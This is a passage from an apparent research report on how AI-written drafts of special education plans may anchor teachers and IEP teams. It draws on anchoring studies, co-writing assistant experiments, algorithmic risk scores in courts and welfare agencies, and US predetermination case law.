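In an invented example, a district asks many teams to plan for the same child. Half the teams, chosen at random, get a draft with 60 minutes of weekly reading support, and the rest get a draft with 180. Teams given the low draft settle on an average of 90 minutes, and teams given the high draft settle on an average of 140. The averages differ by 50 minutes and the drafts by 120, so the index is 50/120, or about 0.42. Over a 36-week school year, the 50-minute weekly difference adds up to 30 hours of teaching.

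The index describes the groups and can hide what individual teams did. The averages would be the same whether every team compromised between the draft and its own view, or five in every 12 signed the draft unchanged while the other seven ignored it and chose about 111 minutes. In the second case, many teams would not have deliberated about the minutes at all.

Weight of advice measures the effect on one person:

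weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

If Jackson's teacher first writes down 100 minutes, then sees a draft with 180 and settles on 140, she has moved 40 of the 80 minutes between her figure and the draft's, so her weight of advice is 0.5. The weight would be zero if she ignored the draft, one if she adopted its figure, and negative if she moved away from it.

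A weight of 0.5 is not in itself a sign of bias, because averaging two independent estimates is sensible when the people making them are about equally good at it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward advice. But an AI draft is often not independent. If the chatbot has only what the teacher typed, its figure of 180 minutes reflects her own notes and whatever is usual in similar plans. She may treat it as a second opinion on Jackson even though it contains no new information about him.

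Nobody can calculate the weight of advice when a teacher starts from a draft, because she never records an initial judgment. Suppose the draft proposes 180 minutes and the final plan gives 140. If she would have chosen 100 on her own, the weight is 0.5, but if she would have chosen 140, it is zero. The district's files would look the same in both cases, so the size of her edit doesn't show how much the draft influenced her.

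Recording people's answers before they see the AI's lets researchers count how often they change their minds. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. If participants had seen the AI's answer first, the researchers would have known only how often they agreed with it.

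### Judges and random numbers

The clearest evidence that an uninformative number can influence experts comes from criminal law. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience a file on a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, along with a clear statement that the number was random. They judged whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

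Some of them might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment junior lawyers rolled dice to set the demand themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. Most of the lawyers (79%) said the result was irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled a nine still gave longer sentences on average. In related experiments, judges were influenced by a heckler in the courtroom and by a journalist asking whether the sentence would be above or below a certain length.

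Experience did not reduce the effect. According to Englich, experienced judges' sentences were as biased as those of junior lawyers, and the only difference was that the judges were more certain of theirs. Experience gave radiologists some protection against an AI's mistakes, but they can look at the image again and see that the AI is wrong. A judge has no such check when three months and nine months are both reasonable sentences.

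Englich, Mussweiler and Strack also looked for the cause and found that arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high demand. If this also happens in schools, a draft could affect the team's reasons as well as its conclusion. A team that sees 180 minutes in the draft might think first of the reading assignments Jackson could not finish, while a team that sees 60 might think first of how much he dislikes standing out. Either team could then explain its decision well and sincerely believe it had worked out the number from his needs.

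*The debiasing paradox*, a comparison of Chinese and American courts, cites a meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments in which relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since a prosecutor's real demand can give a judge information about the case. Random numbers, such as dice rolls, are therefore clearer evidence of bias, but an AI draft is more like a relevant anchor.

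Anchors can also lower a judgment. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, judges who had seen a figure of $75,000 awarded average damages of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 for judges who had not. A low figure in a draft could save a school district a lot of money without anyone arguing for less support.

Most of this research used written cases with no real defendant, and many judges dismiss it for that reason. Court files also show sentences rising with prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors ask for more in worse cases, so judges may be anchored by the demand or may agree with it. The experiments compare group averages, so some judges may not have been susceptible.

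### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect with a working AI system. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then estimated the same images again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown.

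The researchers then calculated how strongly each expert's original estimate and the AI's figure predicted the final answer. The weights were nearly equal, and the AI's was higher under time pressure.

| Condition | Weight of the expert's own estimate | Weight of the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |

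The AI helped on average. The experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Only about half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, so these results don't isolate the effect of sound advice. The experts moved toward the AI's figure whether that made their answer better or worse. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of a threshold used in genetic testing followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, following the AI corrected a mistake.

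The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A second look at an image can bring an expert closer to the true percentage, and the AI's estimate tends to be close to it too. The experts' second estimates would therefore have been related to the AI's even if they had never seen its figure. A group that estimated every image twice without AI would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from the second look, but the study had no such group.

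The effect of time pressure is less open to that objection, since both conditions had the same design. But it is modest, and a ten-second countdown is not much like having 35 plans to write by the end of the month. If the effect carries over to teachers' work, it gives some support to the case for AI drafting as a way to save time. A teacher in less of a hurry might rely on the draft less, provided she spends some of the saved time on the decision.

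The more experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, and on average the experts were more confident with the AI than without it. A team's confidence in a plan that began as an AI draft is therefore poor evidence that the team reached its own view.

### How help with writing moves opinions

Most of an IEP is prose, and a description of a child can favor one goal over another even if it contains no numbers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it up to favor one side.

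People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Accepting suggestions to finish quickly does not fully explain this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned toward the assistant's side.

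Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Statistically, the effects were small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose existing views the assistant supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed.

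A teacher who left a sentence about decoding in Jackson's plan because it was convenient could easily drop it at the meeting when his parents raised something else, but she will defend it if editing the draft has convinced her that decoding is his main need. However, participants answered the survey right after writing their posts, and the effect may not have lasted. A teacher who has taught Jackson for a year also has firmer views about him than most people have about social media. Nobody sets up an IEP tool to argue for decoding, although a tool can favor some goals without anyone intending it.

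Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at how such shifts happen. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, playing back a recording of each session. Several had stopped thinking about what they wanted to say and started asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. One planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". A sound draft can prompt the same response. Jackson does have trouble with long words, so his teacher can agree with every sentence about decoding without asking whether decoding matters most.

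The participants felt in control because they could always reject or rewrite a suggestion. But those who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so it still determined their topic.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant had suggested a topic at least once, the odds of that topic appearing in the person's text were about four times as high. For the words people had written themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association probably arose because the assistant continued whatever the person had begun to write. But the researchers had assigned the favorable and the critical assistants at random, and the two groups wrote about different topics, which suggests that the assistants also influenced what people wrote about.

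*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing a finished draft. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI then wrote a version of each paragraph from the person's bullet points, full text or rating of the proposition, and the person edited it as needed to reflect their opinion. People changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

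Other people, who did not know which paragraphs came from AI, then judged what the writers believed. When they read the AI version, they rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers' confidence as 7.8 points higher. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. About half of the writers who preferred the AI version said it expressed their views better. It may have expressed them more clearly, but that doesn't explain why the writers approved a change they had said they did not want.

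The results support the advice to give the chatbot fuller notes only when those notes are a full paragraph. Averaged over 20 measures, readers' impressions shifted by 10.5 points when the AI had only the person's rating, and by 10.2 when it had bullet points, which are what many teachers type. The shift was between 4.8 and 6 points when the AI had the full paragraph. Warning people about the distortions did not reliably make them edit more, and telling the AI to preserve their position did not help either.

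People may edit AI text less because it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers made substantially fewer changes to scientific abstracts written by AI than to those written by people. The difference came mainly from qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than from the researchers' existing beliefs about AI. Leaving a clear abstract alone is reasonable, but clear wording in a plan might lead the team to accept a goal it would have questioned in a clumsier draft.

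The oncologists in Chen's study did work closer to planning for one person, and when they edited GPT-4's draft replies to patients, their versions stayed close to the drafts. Replies like the much shorter ones they wrote on their own might have been equally acceptable.

### Sameness across cases

A program that drafts plans for many children can make the final plans more alike. Suppose two teams would choose 60 and 180 minutes without a draft, and the program proposes 120 to both. If each team moves five-twelfths of the way to 120, as in the earlier example, they settle on 85 and 155, and the gap between the plans falls from 120 minutes to 70.

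Whether this is a loss depends on the children's needs. If the two teams were planning for the same child, or for two children with the same needs, the draft has made their treatment fairer. The judges who gave such different sentences for the same theft might also have benefited from a common starting point, and families in Somerset had asked for a more consistent process. But if one child needs three times as much help as the other, the draft has moved both plans away from what the children need, and neither team would notice from its own plan.

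Studies of writing have mostly found that AI makes texts more alike. Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that readers found short stories written with AI ideas more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of the AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike on 22 of 29 attributes. The size of the effect depends on the program. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites research by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of essays varied with how diverse the assistant's suggestions were.

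Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared how people and language models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and each came with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions changed the meaning fairly little and in different directions. When three language models revised the same essays using the same comments, they changed the meaning more, and mostly in one direction. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. Having a chatbot tidy a finished plan is therefore safer than having it write one, but it may still change the plan's meaning.

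In another part of the study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with a chatbot available. Among those who relied on it heavily, nearly 70% more of the essays took a neutral position. This may be partly because the heavy users chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view may be more inclined to let a chatbot write for them. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, writers came across as more extreme, perhaps because the AI had been told which side they were on. These studies give good reason to expect that AI drafts will shift plans, but they don't let us predict the direction.

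Translators have worked from machine drafts for much longer. In *Post-editese* (2019), Antonio Toral compared translations that people wrote from scratch with machine translations that people edited. The edited ones used simpler and more standard language and stayed closer to the wording of the source text. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A translator who sees an acceptable sentence has little reason to look for another, even though she might have written a different one from scratch.

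The preschool study by Rakap and Balikci seems to suggest the opposite, because teachers with ChatGPT wrote proportionally more goals in areas such as self-care and movement. But AI can widen the range of goals in each plan while making the plans more alike. For example, ten teachers might each write goals in two favorite areas, which vary from teacher to teacher. With a chatbot, all ten might cover the same five areas. Each child's plan would be broader, but the plans would differ less from one another. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to compare the plans with one another as well as count the goals in each area.

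Sameness is easiest to see in details that nobody argues about, such as the 80% success mark in most of the plans from the Georgetown audit. Identical goals are harder to judge. Two children with dyslexia may both need to work on decoding, so a district that found the same goal in both plans would have to check the children's assessments before calling it a fault.

### A team with two sound drafts

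In the experiments on sentencing, tissue images and political writing, people worked alone and had little or nothing at stake. None of them had to plan for a child they knew or defend the result to the child's parents. The experiments also don't show what happens when a team discusses one of two drafts that specialists have judged equally good. The anchoring index could measure how much the draft affects the team's choice of goals as well as minutes. If 70% of teams chose decoding as a goal when the draft proposed it, and 30% did when the draft proposed longer texts, the draft would have shifted the share choosing decoding by 40 percentage points.

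Research on lawsuits suggests that a discussion would only partly weaken the effect, even if the Millers proposed a very different number of minutes. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes a study concluding that a defendant's counterproposal works "to some extent" but cannot substantially reduce the effect of the first demand. The draft may also change what the Millers propose. Englich reports that defense lawyers adjust their recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without being aware of it, and suggests that defendants might be better off if the defense spoke first. If the Millers would have asked for 60 minutes before seeing a draft with 180, they might ask for 100 afterward and believe they had wanted that all along.

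## Do judges and caseworkers depart from machine recommendations?

Some American courts have used machine recommendations for more than twenty years, and judges often reject them. If people drift toward whatever a machine proposes, officials who get such recommendations every day should follow most of them. Most of the evidence concerns risk scores, which estimate, for example, how likely someone is to commit another crime, and usually come with a recommendation. The official who receives a risk score has the final say, as an IEP team does, although the score is not a draft of the decision.

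### What officials would have decided anyway

Officials may agree with a machine without deferring to it, so researchers also need to know what officials decide when they can't see the recommendation. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides this comparison. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner either releases the person on a signed promise to return or requires cash bail. A program called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the commissioner only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues,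 2024) compares the decisions in 1,891 of these cases with the recommendations.

| Commissioner's decision | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation provided |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Released the person when the program recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Required cash bail when the program recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioners made the recommended decision about three times out of four when they saw the program's recommendation, and 70% of the time when they didn't. Seeing it added only about 5.6 percentage points, so the right-hand column alone doesn't show how often they deferred to the program.

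Imai and colleagues had earlier found that the scores had little overall effect on decisions in this trial. Commissioners released 705 people on a signed promise in each group. The recommendation made them stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and the changes canceled out. A district that compared only the average minutes of support before and after it introduced AI drafts could miss a similar shift.

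The effect was larger among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that commissioners released 45% of these people on a signed promise when they had the score and 58% when they didn't. But the trial found no significant change in new crimes or missed court dates. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. Ignoring the recommendations therefore probably did little harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime.

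Judges in Utah departed from the same instrument far more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 cases from a randomized trial there. When the instrument recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation still required cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who didn't see it (both calculated from the published shares). They departed this often even though they held no hearing and had little to read besides the charges, the criminal history and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. Departures usually made the decision harsher in Utah and more lenient in Dane County. In both places, officials seem to have kept largely to their own practice.

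### Which recommendations Virginia judges rejected

In 2002 Virginia began to score people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offenses across the state. If someone scored below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a checked box recommending an alternative to jail or prison, or at least a shorter term. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases.

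The checked box did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The groups were very similar, but only one had the box checked. Offenders with the checked box were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This comparison is nearly as good as an experiment for people close to the cutoff, but it is weak evidence about anyone else.

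Virginia had designed the score to keep low-risk people out of jail, yet the overall rate of imprisonment for these offenses did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges responded as much to the lack of a recommendation as to a recommendation, and became harsher toward offenders who didn't get one. Similarly, if a draft leaves out assistive technology, a team might take that to mean the child doesn't need any.

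Judges also departed more for some people than for others. Offenders under 23 tended to score as high risk, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders', but it rose by only four. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the departures as systematic and suggest that judges had aims other than preventing crime. The judges weighed something that the score left out, which is a good reason to keep a person in charge.

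In the courts where the score seemed to matter most, the gap between sentences for Black and white defendants grew, partly because judges more often departed from high scores to be lenient toward white defendants than toward Black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which judges who used the scores also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

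Most convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences. The 44% therefore includes negotiated sentences as well as judges' own choices, and judges alone may have followed the recommendations more or less often.

### Caseworkers with wrong scores

Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, do work closer to that of an English council caseworker. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a program has used county records to score most calls from 1 to 20. It flags the highest-risk calls for investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to reject a flag.

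After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) could therefore compare the scores screeners saw with those the program should have shown. Screeners sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those the program had flagged by mistake.

Screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When social workers visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

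These screeners did much better than the physicians in Biro's study, most of whom missed each planted error. But the screeners sent more than half of the wrongly flagged calls for investigation, and nobody knows how many they would have sent without the flag. Many of the errors were small, so some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still listen to the caller and look up the county's records. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. A caseworker writing an EHC plan can read the psychologist's and therapists' reports, if she takes the time. But a teacher who has used AI drafts since her first year may never have learned to write a plan without one.

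Polish job centers seem to show the opposite. From 2014 to 2019 they had to use a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A clerk interviewed the person on a computer, and the program added up points for the answers. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, critics of the previous system had objected that it left too much to clerks' discretion. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third.

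Clerks could change the profile, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they changed fewer than one in a hundred. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the software recorded each change and that the clerk was supposed to type in a justification. A clerk with a line of people waiting therefore had good reasons to leave the profile unchanged.

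Clerks may have deferred less than the low rate suggests. The program took eight of its 24 answers from existing records and the other 16 from the interview. A clerk who thought someone belonged in another profile could in principle record an answer differently, and the system would not count this as a change. HIIG notes that clerks used the program in different ways, and that unemployed people tried to game it. Similarly, a teacher might reword her notes until a chatbot produces the goal she wants. The final plan would then match the AI draft exactly, even though she had chosen the goal.

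### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine too much. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and read that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in this sense.

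In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The two researchers call this selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

People can treat advice from a machine and an expert alike and still accept it more readily when it fits what they already believe. An average rejection rate can hide this. If reviewers accept 60% of the suggestions that fit a stereotype and 40% of those that don't, and there are equal numbers of both, they reject half overall, which looks like independent judgment.

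Dutch police officers showed a similar preference when researchers gave them a mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and adding explanations did not affect their trust. This preference protects people from machine errors that an officer finds implausible, but not from errors that match the officer's intuition.

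Teachers may therefore find the stereotyped IEP drafts in the Georgetown audit harder to correct than the odd ones. A teacher will probably delete a monthly religious discussion group that nobody asked for, but she may keep a claim that a boy is good with technology because it seems plausible for a boy with autism.

When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they found no selective adherence. They ran this study soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though nobody knows how long that lasted.

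### The Loomis decision

American courts have allowed risk scores on the assumption that judges can disregard them. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after seeing a report that rated him high risk on COMPAS, a commercial program. As Judicature's *Assessing Risk* explains, Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret, so nobody could check whether the score relied on improper information. He also objected to the program's use of gender.

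The court upheld the sentence but ruled that the score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges may consider it along with other information, but they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The report must also include written warnings that, among other things, the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, the score is based on data about groups, and some studies have questioned whether such scores rate minority offenders too high. In the court's view, a judge who knew these limits could still sentence Loomis as an individual. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

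Judges in Virginia and Utah often went against the recommendation, which supports part of this reasoning. The evidence from those states gives less support to the idea that a judge can tell how much the score mattered. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be true, but most of the German lawyers who rolled dice before sentencing also said the result had not affected their decision.

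The requirement to give independent reasons is probably a better safeguard than the warnings. A number comes without reasons, so the judge has to find them in the facts of the case. If a program also wrote the reasons, a judge could nominally meet the requirement by signing them.

### Two federal orders

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. The orders misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants, not the judges' staff, pointed out the errors.

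In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". Both judges said the published text was an early draft that had not gone through the usual review, which includes checking citations. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

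If their accounts are right, nobody reviewed the drafts in these cases. The cases therefore show that an AI draft can look finished enough for a court to publish it by mistake, not that reviewers overlook errors. An IEP has some protection against this because the team normally has to meet before the plan takes effect.

Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals's corrected opinion in New Jersey again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Wingate likewise wrote that the mistakes in his case did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment. Either judge may have decided the case before the draft existed, in which case the AI would only have helped to justify the decision. The letters don't show when either judge decided. The two cases also became known only because the errors were obvious. If a judge signed a sound AI draft without much thought,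 the parties would have no reason to complain.

Both judges tightened their procedures. Neals put his previously oral ban on AI for research and drafting into writing. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft independently before the judge sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each case cited. The printed cases should expose invented quotations, but they would not show that the draft had left out a good argument for the other side.

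The federal courts as a whole have taken a more permissive approach. On July 31, 2025, they received interim guidance written by an AI task force that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) had set up earlier that year. The guidance lets judges and staff experiment with AI but recommends that they independently verify all its output and consider whether to disclose its use. It also cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. In October the office was still working on permanent policy.

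### A score and a draft

Officials departed from these recommendations at very different rates, and departing cost them more effort in some places than in others.

| Setting | What it took to depart | Recommendations not followed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail | Nothing extra | 24.5% | Agreement rose by 5.6 points |
| Virginia alternatives to jail | Nothing extra | 56% | Imprisonment was 6 points lower just below the cutoff |
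| Allegheny County flagged calls | A supervisor's approval | 34% | Investigations of high-risk calls rose from 58% to 71% |
| Polish job centers | A recorded change and a typed justification | Under 1% | No comparison without the program |

The difficulty of rejecting a recommendation does not fully explain how often people do so. Allegheny screeners rejected more recommendations than Dane County commissioners, even though the screeners needed a supervisor's approval, partly because the commissioners already agreed with the program most of the time. The measured effects better fit the idea that recommendations have more influence when they are harder to reject, since the largest effect is in Allegheny County. But the effects come from different kinds of study, and the Allegheny figures compare periods before and after the launch, when other things may have changed.

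Virginia judges must give written reasons when they sentence outside the state's recommended range, and about 80% of sentences fall within it. Judges don't have to give reasons for ignoring the checked box, and they ignored it more than half the time. The need to write reasons may explain some of the difference, although the range may also be closer to what judges would have chosen anyway.

The main obstacle to departing from an AI draft is the work of writing something else. A judge who disregards a score still has the file and has no more to write than before. If Jackson's teacher replaces the draft's decoding goal, she probably also has to change the description of his present levels and the services, because those sections lead up to decoding.

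A draft can also make checking seem unnecessary. The Allegheny program displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the fault if the program had also shown the information behind the score. But screeners might equally have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the original records. An AI draft contains such a summary. A caseworker who reads that a girl "benefits from small group work" may feel she already knows what the speech therapist recommended.

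The police experiment is some evidence against this worry, since explanations did not make officers trust the system more. But the officers read explanations of a recommendation and did not have to write reasons of their own. A teacher can use the draft's reasons as her own, both in the plan and when she talks to the parents.

On the other hand, a draft is easier to dispute than a score. Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had calculated his score, but the Millers can read that Jackson "requires instruction in a separate setting" and object that he doesn't. A draft also contains many proposals, so a team can reject one and keep the rest. But the Millers are unlikely to bring a replacement goal to the meeting. If they object to the decoding goal, someone from the school will have to write another on the spot or send one later. Keeping the goal and adding a sentence about their concerns would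 be much quicker.

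## What special education law counts as deliberation over a draft

A school that keeps a decoding goal over the Millers' objection has not necessarily broken the law. The IDEA does not require a team to agree with the parents, but it entitles them to a real chance to influence the plan. Long before AI, courts had to decide whether parents still have that chance when the school comes to the meeting with a draft.

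### The Education Department's advice on drafts

The U.S. Department of Education addressed draft IEPs in the commentary it published with its 2006 special education rules. It encouraged staff to come to the meeting ready to discuss evaluation findings and preliminary recommendations, and wrote that parents have the right to bring their own. It did not encourage schools to prepare a draft IEP, "particularly if doing so would inhibit a full discussion of the child's needs". A school that does prepare one should give the parents a copy before the meeting and tell them at the start that the services in it are only proposals. The school may not complete the final IEP before the meeting.

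The Wyoming Department of Education (2012) lists a 1991 appeals court ruling that bringing a draft to a meeting does not violate the required procedure. Howey, in *Can the IEP Team Prepare a "Draft IEP" Before an IEP Meeting?*, recommends sending parents the draft well in advance and asking them to reply with concerns and questions, so that staff can prepare answers or alternatives before the meeting.

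The same advice applies whether a teacher or a chatbot writes the draft. But a chatbot can now turn preliminary recommendations into a full draft in seconds, a task that took a teacher hours in 2006. Teams that would once have brought a page of suggestions may therefore bring a complete plan, which the Department hoped to discourage.

### When preparation becomes predetermination

Later judges treat *Spielberg v. Henrico County Public Schools* (1988) as the leading case on predetermination. Jonathan Spielberg, a 19-year-old with a severe intellectual disability, attended a residential school in Pennsylvania at his Virginia county's expense. In 1985 county officials wrote a series of letters about moving him to a local day school before they held the meeting to write his IEP. The Fourth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts, ruled that the officials had chosen the school first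 and then written a plan to carry out the choice. It wrote that "after the fact involvement" by the parents "is not enough."

Parents can also attend every meeting, argue their case and still have no influence. This happened in the Sixth Circuit's *Zachary Deal v. Hamilton Bd. of Ed* (2004). Zachary, a Tennessee boy with autism, was making impressive progress in an intensive one-on-one program that his parents paid for at home. They asked the school district to fund it, but the district kept offering its own program. A trial judge found no predetermination because the Deals had argued forcefully at every meeting. The appeals court disagreed, concluding that the district had an unofficial policy of refusing such programs, so nothing the parents said could have changed the outcome.

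Nobody produced a written policy. The evidence was what the staff had said and done:

- One employee told the parents that "the powers that be" were not implementing such programs.
- Another wished people would pay their taxes so that the district could provide one.
- An internal memo flagged Zachary's as a "sensitive case".
- A supervisor told the parents that they could not ask questions at one of the meetings.

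The district replied that the Deals had helped describe Zachary's present levels and set his goals. The court was not persuaded, because the district could not show that their opinions had counted when it chose the services.

Two years later, in *David Nack Ex Rel. Alice Nack v. Orange City School District* (2006), the same court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for the school. Staff had drafted parts of David's seventh-grade plan in advance, and his mother, herself a special education teacher, argued that they had already decided to put him in a special education classroom for part of the day. But the team held three meetings on the plan, she took an active part in all of them, and the school appeared to take her suggestions seriously. "Predetermination is not synonymous with preparation," the court wrote. The team still chose the classroom she opposed. A school can therefore win without changing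 the disputed decision, provided that it was willing to change it.

Staff who fill in a form too early can also avoid predetermination by reconsidering the decision. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *G.C.A. et al v. Williamson County Board of Education* (2022), staff had entered the name of a public middle school on a boy's paperwork before his IEP meeting. His mother wanted a private school, and the district called another meeting to consider it. The first meeting had taken four hours and 45 minutes, and one participant recalled that the second ran longer. The judge found no predetermination, but was concerned about a district practice of not placing students in private schools for mental health reasons unless a psychiatrist said they needed to be in hospital. The judge warned that applying this practice without exception could well lead to predetermination.

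In all these cases the judges asked whether staff were willing to listen and whether the parents could have changed the result. The Sixth Circuit said staff must come to the meeting with "suggestions and open minds, not a required course of ...". Parents generally have to prove that the school failed this test, which is hard without evidence such as a memo or a careless remark from staff.

AI drafting could give parents new evidence that a district decided on a plan before the meeting. If a teacher had asked a chatbot to write a plan for a boy who "will go to the resource room for reading", her prompt would look much like the letters in the Spielberg case. Earlier versions of the document might also show what, if anything, the team changed at the meeting. And a district that set up its tool to propose only the services it already offers would have written down the kind of policy that the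 Deals had to prove from scattered remarks.

### When a fault costs the child an appropriate education

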